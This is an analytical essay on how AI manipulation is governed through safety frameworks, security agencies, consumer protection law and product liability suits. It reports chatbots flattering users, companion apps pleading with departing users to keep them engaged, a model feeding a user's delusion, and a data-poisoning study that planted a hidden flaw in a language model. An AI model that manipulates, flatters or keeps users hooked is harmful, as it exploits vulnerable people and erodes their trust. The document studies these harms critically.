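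Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025. Under the current version, published in April (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified situations where a lot is at stake, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. If tests suggest that a model is approaching this level, the company assesses the danger and draws up a response. A model that reaches the threshold needs a documented safety case before external release. The safeguards may include further training, monitoring, user verification and action against accounts.

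The framework treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use deployed or stolen models. This definition fits a propagandist who uses Gemini to manipulate voters better than it fits Google tuning Gemini to keep people talking. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. In April it added a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm, and applied it only to weapons and to models that might escape human control. Manipulation that does moderate damage to many people therefore has no threshold of its own, though the company says its other safety practices cover less severe risks.

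Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how it tested a model against the threshold. The test worked like the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues. In Britain, 189 people read one-sided cards and 421 talked to a model told to persuade them, which could use manipulative techniques if it chose. The researchers reported results as odds ratios. If a share *p*₁ of the people who talked to the model sign a petition, and a share *p*₀ of those who read the cards, then

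odds ratio = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. If 40 per cent signed after talking to the model and 30 per cent after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be about 1.56.

Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between it and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They concluded that it had not come near the level that would trigger an alert. However, the comparison between models could have missed a smaller difference. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about ten percentage points or more in a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition. Google DeepMind did not say how large an odds ratio would trigger an alert, so outsiders cannot check how near the model came. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,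 an outside review, welcomes the latest changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

The newer model also used manipulative language more often than the old one, whether or not the researchers had told it to persuade. This did not count towards the threshold, which depends on results. A company can defend that choice in a framework about severe harm, since an appeal to guilt that persuades nobody is not a severe harm. But a consumer agency would want to know about the increase. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and AI agents, and is considering how to test people's deeply held beliefs ethically.

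By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as a medium risk. The revised framework reserves its strictest process for dangers that are severe, measurable and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

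Ten days later the company finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Testing under the old category would probably not have caught the flattery, because it measured how well a model could change people's minds when asked to, while the updated model agreed with what people already thought.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion. The company instead prohibits influence operations in its usage policy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons, as Google DeepMind does. The companies' differences matter less in Europe, where the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

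### Which governments still do this work

The United States has closed or cut most of the offices that dealt with foreign influence. In December 2024, Congress let the authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, accusing it of censoring Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that other units would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. An American provider that uncovers a foreign operation now has fewer officials to tell and more responsibility for deciding what to do.

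European governments have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the EEAS opened a situational awareness hub meant to turn analysis into quicker responses. France set up VIGINUM in 2021 under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. Sweden founded its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022, and within weeks it was publicly rebutting a campaign that accused Swedish social workers of kidnapping Muslim children. The agency also trains officials and journalists, and its mandate covers foreign influence, not speech among Swedes.

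### Who does the defending

The security framing handles covert foreign campaigns better than any alternative, because it works without a customer, a sale or a defendant within reach of a court. It works less well when a government applies it to the companies that run the systems. The EEAS playbook lists platforms and service providers among the defenders at every stage. EU law does let regulators fine a platform that neglects serious risks, but even then the regulator judges the platform by how well it kept attackers out, and the bank's annuity assistant would pass that test.

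The security framing also makes the public partly responsible for defence, since "resilience" includes teaching people to recognise manipulation. Some of that teaching is clearly worthwhile. But when Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that promoted sponsored books, most of the effect remained even with a clear label and a warning, and a grieving customer is unlikely to do better than a calm volunteer choosing an e-book. Others can also use resilience as a reason to do less. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, partly because it expects "social defenses" to work against large-scale misuse. It does not say who will build those defences or pay for them.

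### When security becomes an argument for emergency powers

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something valued, such as a state or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The book calls this process securitisation. In this theory, the threat may be real, but treating it as a matter of survival is still a choice with drawbacks, since it cuts short the usual argument about evidence and alternatives.

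Some writing on information operations treats manipulation as a security threat. In *Technology and Information Warfare*, Lin (2021) told a congressional subcommittee that information warfare could become an "existential threat to American civilization and democracy". The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, opens the EEAS report by calling the information space "a frontline". The same report finds that most operations in 2025 had little real engagement.

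Exceptional measures against manipulation can go as far as annulling an election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the government declassified intelligence about a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced one of the suspicious campaigns to payments by a mainstream Romanian party. Russian interference remains possible, but the report suggests that the court acted before anyone had established who was behind the manipulation, and the annulled votes could not be restored afterwards.

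Jankowicz (2021), often cited on this subject, made a different complaint in *Technology and Information Warfare*. She told the same subcommittee that American efforts had been "largely securitized", meaning that they involved mainly the defence, homeland security and state departments and the intelligence agencies. She said they responded to elections and other single events and rarely built up the public's resistance. She wanted to involve departments of education and health, along with local government, and to set up a coordinating office in the White House. She was asking for a wider defence that included public resilience, so her testimony does not support critics who see resilience as a burden on users. A year later the Department of Homeland Security appointed her to run a Disinformation Governance Board. Opponents called it a "Ministry of Truth", and its placement in a security department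 did not reassure them. The department suspended it after three weeks.

Despite his alarm, Lin thought the military was the wrong body to protect the public. Pentagon policy forbids information operations directed at American audiences, and he thought this ruled out even attempts to protect them. He also warned that the word "warfare" implies a leading role for soldiers. The most serious problem he raised was that foreign and domestic speech are hard to separate. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Russian media and an American radio show both spread the unsupported claim that left-wing activists were behind it. Suppressing the claim to stop Russian media would also have silenced Americans who had a constitutional right to repeat it.

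Defenders of the framing have a good answer to part of this criticism. The EEAS says its instruments target conduct, such as hidden identities and illegal funding, rather than opinions. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, ask for media education, audits of AI systems and rules that remove the commercial rewards for falsehood, none of which requires emergency powers. They also point out that propagandists now target machines as well as people. This partly answers the objection about low engagement, because the Pravda network can influence a chatbot's users without attracting human readers. Their most striking evidence is a study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in a language model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the flaw made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier than making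 it consistently express a political belief.

France's VIGINUM is an example of a security agency restrained by law. It may look only for foreign interference and may collect only publicly accessible content from large platforms, and an ethics committee oversees its work. These rules guard against much of what securitisation theorists fear. They also prevent the agency from reading private conversations with a chatbot, so it must depend on the provider to report on them.

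## Bringing a consumer protection case

Unlike VIGINUM, a consumer protection agency can order a company to hand over its records, and it can sue. In the United States, the FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar statute. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an agency must prove for unfairness and for deception.

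- A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers or is likely to, if the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and if the claim or omission is material, which means that it matters to what people choose or do.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

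An agency can win on either ground without proving that the company meant to harm anyone. For example, a companion app might answer a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas and colleagues found in their experiment that such messages keep people talking.

### Whether "I need you" is deceptive

The simplest argument is that an AI companion's message "I need you" is false, because software does not need anyone. The FTC has acted against false affection before. In 2014 JDI Dating, which ran dating websites, paid $616,165 to settle charges that it had sent new members flirtatious messages from invented profiles and that members had bought subscriptions to reply. But those members thought a person had written to them, whereas someone who installs an AI companion knows that it is software. The provider will say that "I need you" is a line of dialogue that no sensible adult takes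 literally.

That defence is weaker if the provider aims the app at people who may take the line literally. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of a targeted group, such as children, would understand the message. An app advertised to lonely people as a partner who truly cares would be easier to challenge than one advertised as interactive fiction.

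A better argument may be that the app misleads by omission. The user assumes the plea is part of the character, when the company may have kept it because it lengthens conversations. To prove this, the agency would need internal records showing that the company measured the effect of such messages or trained its model to produce replies that keep people talking.

Materiality should be the easiest element to prove. Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described it in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* as "what affects the choices or conduct of consumers", and the experiment measured conduct. But he thought that claims about a product's secondary characteristics were less likely to be material, and he called price a primary characteristic and privacy often a secondary one. A provider might argue that a character's sincerity is secondary too,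 though that seems implausible for a product whose main attraction is affection.

Deception law does not cover the tactic that worked best in the experiment, because a message like "I want to say one more thing" is true if the app then says one more thing. The bank's assistant in the annuity conversation poses the same difficulty. The agency could complain only that the assistant never explained why it had mentioned the customer's brother.

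### What a steered person can avoid

Unfairness does not require a misleading statement, so it suits both cases better. Injury would be the weakest part of a case against the companion app. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, trivial harm does not count and emotional distress ordinarily does not either, though a small harm to many people can. The lost time adds up across a popular app's users, but a judge would want to know what it was worth. The agency would have a stronger case if the app charged by the message, because users would have lost money, or if it had evidence of a health risk. Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependence on relationship-seeking models, which is useful evidence, although their trial did not test pleading by itself.

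The provider's best argument is that anyone could easily have avoided the harm by closing the app, as most people in the experiment soon did, and that those who stayed did so by choice.

Gillis and colleagues explain that a harm is not unfair if consumers had "a free and informed choice" and chose the course that led to it. Even if consumers could have left, the FTC can therefore argue that their choice was not free. The 1980 statement supports this argument. In it, the FTC wrote that it usually relies on consumers to look after themselves, but that it will act when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to their making free decisions. One of its examples was undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients. The FTC regarded this practice as unfair even though the patients could have refused to buy.

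Taken too far, this reasoning would make all effective advertising unfair, since anyone who gave in to an advertisement could say it had overcome their judgement. An agency therefore needs a way to distinguish steering from ordinary persuasion, and a randomised trial like the one by De Freitas and colleagues could provide it. Most adults can still resist a chatbot's emotional plea to stay, and a court would probably say so. The claim that users cannot reasonably avoid the harm is much more convincing for people who already depend on the app, especially if the company can identify them from its own data, so an agency would do better to bring the case on their behalf than on behalf of every user.

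The provider may also say that users could have picked a different app. Federal courts ask whether consumers had reason to anticipate the harm and had the means to avoid it. A new user has no reason to expect the companion to plead with them. By the time it does, switching apps may mean losing months of shared history.

The remaining element is whether the benefits outweigh the harm. A provider will describe the comfort that its app gives to isolated people, and some of that comfort is real. But the agency is challenging the app's plea for users to stay, so it should compare the app with and without that plea. Flourish, the wellness app in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, let users leave without manipulating them. Sycophancy is harder to assess this way because many users enjoy being agreed with, and removing the flattery may also make the system less pleasant to talk to.

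Congress added a ban on "abusive" practices in financial products in 2010. Gillis and colleagues note that it covers taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests, or of their reasonable reliance on a company to act in those interests. This describes the annuity conversation well, but an annuity is a form of insurance, and lawyers could argue about whether the ban applies to it. State law may not help the customer either. Few states prohibit abusive conduct, and twenty-one exempt insurance companies from their consumer protection statutes.

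### The European approach

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 deals with pressure more directly. It bans "aggressive" practices as well as misleading ones, so a business can breach it without saying anything false. A practice is aggressive if the business uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice, and so leads them, or is likely to lead them, to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

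Regulators who assess such a practice must consider whether the business knowingly exploited a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. No American test fits the annuity conversation as closely. The bank would probably dispute "knowingly", because perhaps no employee had read the assistant's stored record that the man's brother had died. If courts accepted that defence, a business could avoid responsibility by storing such facts in software without any employee reading them.

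The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. The pleading companion's appeal is similar, but it is for more conversation rather than a purchase. A regulator would have to prove undue influence instead, by arguing that a provider has power over a user who is attached to its product and has confided in it.

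Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered customers unrelated insurance along with personal loans. The court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, but it did not treat the lender's sales method as automatically aggressive. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the business could foresee this, the authority judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. The European Commission's 2021 guidance adds vulnerability that depends on circumstances, which could cover bereavement or loneliness.

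The greatest limitation in chatbot cases is that the practice must affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product. In 2013 the Court of Justice extended this to closely related decisions, such as entering a shop. The Commission's guidance goes further and includes continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, staying in a conversation with a companion app would count, but the guidance does not bind courts.

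The directive does not cover political persuasion on any reading. If a provider's chatbot talks people out of supporting a party, it may have changed their votes, but it has not led them to buy, keep or cancel anything. A consumer authority could act only on a commercial aspect of the case, for instance if the provider had sold subscriptions by advertising the chatbot as politically neutral.

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to cover some of these gaps. In October 2024 it published a review which found that existing consumer law dealt poorly with dark patterns, addictive design and personalised selling that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, and companies usually get time to comply,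 so new duties are unlikely to apply to companion apps before 2028. Until then, European authorities have to use the 2005 directive.

### The FTC's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC, by a 3–0 vote, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and check for harm before and after release. The answers about engagement may be the most useful to someone investigating manipulation, because they could show whether a company knew that a tactic kept people talking.

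The orders began a study that concentrated on children and teenagers. The FTC issued them under a power that lets it conduct wide-ranging research without a specific law enforcement purpose. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff's report until September 2024.

More recently, the agency seems to have begun investigating. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) mentions an Axios report that the FTC sent civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for evidence) to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Axios attributed this to one person familiar with the matter. The demands reportedly concern safety incidents, so they may have little to do with how chatbots retain or influence users.

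### What the states allege

State attorneys general have moved faster. On 10 December 2025, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) announced a bipartisan letter demanding better quality control and safeguards for chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other AI companies. Forty-two attorneys general took part, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards*. The letter cannot compel the companies to act, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't warned.

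On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The same outside lawyers worked on the complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The claims differ somewhat. Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, lists consumer fraud and consumer protection statutes, as well as a Nebraska law on designing online services for children. Texas sued on 23 October, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Florida had sued in June, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued in November.

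The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to manipulate people and of lying about how safe it is. They often make the two accusations together, but proving each one takes different evidence.

| Allegation | Kind | Evidence a state would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust | Design | Training records, engagement targets, effects on users |
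| ChatGPT flatters users and mimics emotion, which builds dependence | Design | Trials or usage data showing dependence |
| ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents (Arizona) | Design | Transcripts, and how often it happens |
| ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" (Texas) | Design, argued as a false claim | What users believed, and whether it affected their use |
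| OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, including through its age ratings | Safety claim | The statements, and evidence of danger |
| OpenAI presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable | Safety claim | The statements, and evidence of errors |
| OpenAI did not keep a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research | Safety claim | The pledge, and records of spending |

False safety claims are the main charge in the eight suits. Bernard and Hendrix describe ChatGPT's sycophancy and mimicked emotion as further evidence, which the states use to argue that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. Most of the harms in the complaints are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. These allegations do not show that ChatGPT bypassed anyone's judgement, because many of them would be just as serious if it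 had given the advice in a flat voice to someone who felt no attachment to it.

Texas comes closest to treating manipulation as an offence in itself. In the petition, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the state alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human feelings to "earn the trust and further engagement of its users". This makes the pretence a false statement about the product, so it falls under deception law. OpenAI can answer, as the companion app would, that users know they are talking to software. Texas would then need evidence that some users, most likely teenagers, were misled anyway. Elsewhere in the petition, Texas complains that minors have become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion", a phrase also used in Florida's complaint.

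In January 2026, Kentucky filed a case against Character Technologies that is more directly about a companion app. According to FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the state alleges that Character.AI "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions" and manipulates minors. The case relies partly on a data protection statute, which may suit manipulation better than advertising law does because it focuses on what the company learned about a child and how it used the information.

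OpenAI denies that it neglects safety. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. According to OpenAI figures reported in Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

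Those figures weaken any claim that the typical teenager is hooked. They are less informative about the teenagers who most worry the states. If 99 teenagers each spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends five hours, the average is still under 13 minutes. The states should ask for the full distribution of use and for information on what the heaviest users' conversations had in common.

### What a court can order

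An injunction is a court order to stop or change a practice. An injunction against a companion app could forbid any attempt to delay a user who has said goodbye, and a regulator could check compliance by repeating the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Texas wants much broader orders. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state has asked the court to bar minors from ChatGPT, require outside approval of new models, and stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence. None of these three terms would stop ChatGPT from feigning affection for an adult.

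Civil penalties are payments to the government, and their size depends on how a court counts violations. Texas is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI could owe at most $500,000 if the court counted 50 misleading public statements, or $10 billion if it counted a million Texan users. This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle. The FTC usually cannot get a penalty for a company's first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The company must have violated a specific rule, a statute that provides for penalties, or an earlier order.

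Restitution returns money to consumers, and the FTC has obtained large sums in other industries. Mufarrige cites $60 million in refunds from the delivery company Instacart and more than $1.5 billion from Amazon in a case about subscriptions. The Amazon case depended on a statute that forbids enrolling people in subscriptions without their informed consent. Refunds are harder to get without such a statute or rule, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to recover money. Refunds also do little for someone who used a free chatbot and lost time, sleep or friends. A state can ask for the company's gains instead, as Texas has done.

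The FTC has also made companies delete data and the models they built with it. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photographs after the company misled users about the feature. A similar order could reach a companion model trained on conversations obtained by deception. The order would remove the company's gain but might not end the manipulation, since the companion's pleading could come from written instructions rather than training data. Deletion could also hurt the users it was meant to protect, because someone who has confided in a companion for two years may grieve its loss. A court might do better to let users keep their own histories while barring the company from training on them.

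Meta's settlement in August 2026 is the most important precedent for what states can obtain. Levy reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenage addiction to social media and settling claims by nearly every state. The states had used consumer protection law to change a product's design, as they would need to do with a manipulative chatbot. But they had more power against Meta. Forty-two attorneys general took part in that litigation in 2023, whereas eight joined the coordinated action against OpenAI. The safety measures also apply only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

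### Why cases turn into disputes about marketing

It is much easier to prove that a company made a false statement than that its product manipulated someone. A state can compare a safety claim with an internal warning, but to prove manipulation it may need experiments, training records and an expert to explain them. Lawyers therefore tend to present complaints about a product's design as complaints about its marketing. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* reports that when Texas sued Snap over infinite scroll, autoplay and similar features, the state alleged that the company had deceived Texans about the harm these features could do to young users.

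Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, write that the Texas attorney general interprets state law as not requiring proof that any consumer relied on a statement or was harmed by it. On that interpretation, any public statement that departs from a company's practice could support a case. Both are lawyers in private practice, a profession that often defends such companies, but their description fits the suits against Snap and OpenAI.

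A company that loses a marketing case can comply by changing its marketing. It could withdraw the claim that its companion is safe and add a warning that the character may express feelings it does not have, while the character keeps pleading with users. In the book trial by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning left most of the chatbot's influence in place, which suggests that such changes might achieve little. A regulator concerned about manipulation should therefore claim unfairness separately from the start and ask for an order that names the tactic.

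### Who decides to sue

The law may cover a practice that no agency chooses to pursue. Mufarrige said in March 2026 that the FTC was prioritizing "pocketbook issues", such as hidden fees and unwanted subscriptions. These priorities are sensible, but a free companion app that wastes people's time would rank low among them. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its own order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The White House had told the agency to reconsider actions that might burden AI development.

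State cases also depend on politics and money. All the attorneys general in the October group are Republicans except Arizona's. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, backed Paxton's campaign. OpenAI can reasonably ask why Texas chose it first, though this does not make the allegations false.

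A small office like Iowa's can seek outside help to take on a company of OpenAI's size. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), dated 29 April, the Iowa Attorney General's office asked permission to hire a private law firm on a contingent fee, which depends on how much the state recovers. Iowa might not have been able to afford the case otherwise. One drawback is that the firm gains more from a large payment than from an order that changes how ChatGPT behaves.

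Most consumer protection cases end in settlements, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. A settlement can bring refunds and design changes years before a final judgment would, which is better for many victims. But the $18 billion agreement with Meta contains no ruling on which features broke the law, and a settlement with OpenAI would leave the same question open for chatbots. The next attorney general to sue over a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay would still have to persuade a judge that users may be unable to avoid the harm even though they can close the app.

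## Suing over a chatbot as a defective product

An injured user or a bereaved family can sue the provider without waiting for an attorney general to act. To win a product liability claim, they must show that the chatbot is a product, that a defect in it caused an injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. The provider is then strictly liable, so it has to pay even if it took reasonable care. Most claimants also sue for negligence, which requires them to prove that the provider was careless but not that the chatbot is a product.

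SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces strict liability to Roger Traynor, a California judge. He reasoned that buyers of mass-produced goods could not check them for hidden dangers, while manufacturers could prevent many injuries and insure against the rest. People who download a chatbot are in much the same position as those buyers.

### A chatbot that feeds a delusion

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are signalling to him with their porch lights. The chatbot replies that he is unusually perceptive. It stores what he said about the lights, and over the next six weeks it helps him work out what the signals mean. He stops sleeping, loses his job and spends a month in a psychiatric hospital. If he sues, damage will be easier to prove than the rest of his case, because he has a recognised illness and medical bills.

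California courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The man's lawyer would argue that people expect a chatbot to get facts wrong, but not to help a sick man decode porch lights. The provider would reply that consumers have no settled expectations about such a complicated technology, and California courts do reserve this test for products that people can judge from everyday experience. The test also protects consumers less as a danger becomes familiar, because they come to expect it. After the publicity about GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, a provider could say that everyone knows chatbots flatter people.

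Under the risk-benefit test, courts weigh a design's benefits against its risks, taking into account the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. In California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the provider has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that proving this may be difficult for chatbots, because nobody programs a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does.

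However, the claimant only has to show that another version would have behaved better, not explain why the model produced a particular sentence. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one within days, which is good evidence that a less flattering design was feasible.

It is harder to design a chatbot that recognises delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or 7 in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about 6 users in every 10,000 who might need help and about 100 who did not. Those 100 would lose little if the chatbot declined to agree with them and suggested that they talk to someone, but they would lose a lot if the provider closed their accounts. The man's lawyer should therefore propose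 the milder alternative.

The man could also claim failure to warn. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the harmful behaviour of the GPT-4o update in May 2025, so it could hardly deny knowing about that danger afterwards. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not cover the risk that it will agree with a user's delusions. But he would have to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened, and by the third week he might have taken it for another signal. A warning before he fell ill, or one that reached his family, would have been more likely to help.

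### Garcia and the line between an app and its words

Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have usually treated software as a service. The main ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law did not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas" (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

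On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) lists the defects that Garcia alleged: characters with human mannerisms, no confirmation of users' ages, no way to exclude indecent content and no tools for reporting problems. Conway accepted that the conversations may have harmed Setzer, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made them possible. She also let Garcia sue Google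 as a component maker, because it had allegedly supplied technology that the app needed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Her distinction is easy to apply to age checks and much harder to apply to manipulation. A chatbot's human mannerisms consist largely of words. Its flattery comes from training, which is a design choice, but each flattering reply also expresses something. The man with the porch lights would do best to base his claim on things engineers control, such as a training signal that rewarded agreement and a memory that kept returning to the lights, and use the replies as evidence of what those choices did. If he complained only that the chatbot had told him his neighbours were signalling, a judge might say he was suing over an idea.

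No appeal court has reviewed the line Conway drew. She refused the company's request for an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the two companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

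### The social media verdict

California judges had already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that platforms such as Instagram and YouTube were not products, but she allowed negligence claims. According to SCOCAblog, she thought negligence was more adaptable to new technology and that product liability tests did not suit platforms that everyone uses differently. In March 2026, the jury in one of those negligence cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

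The verdict is a warning to chatbot providers that jurors will blame a design for psychological harm. The jury never considered the product liability claims, so the verdict is not authority for calling a chatbot a product. But it suggests that the man with the porch lights could win without a product liability claim if he proved that the provider was careless. For example, he might show that it released a model after its own testers had raised doubts, as some of OpenAI's testers did about the GPT-4o update.

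In *Neville v. Snap*, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat and let product liability claims continue. A federal court took a middle course by asking whether each disputed feature resembled a product. SCOCAblog goes further and argues that an app is a product whatever its users see, just as a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The comparison is less convincing for chatbots because a hammer's user decides where it strikes, while a chatbot generates the harmful words itself. This gives the chatbot's provider a closer connection to the injury than a platform has when it displays strangers' posts, but it also makes the product harder to separate from the ideas it expresses.

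### Raine and the suits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in its November reply that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The referrals show that ChatGPT had safeguards, but the family can also use them to ask why the conversations continued after so many signs of danger.

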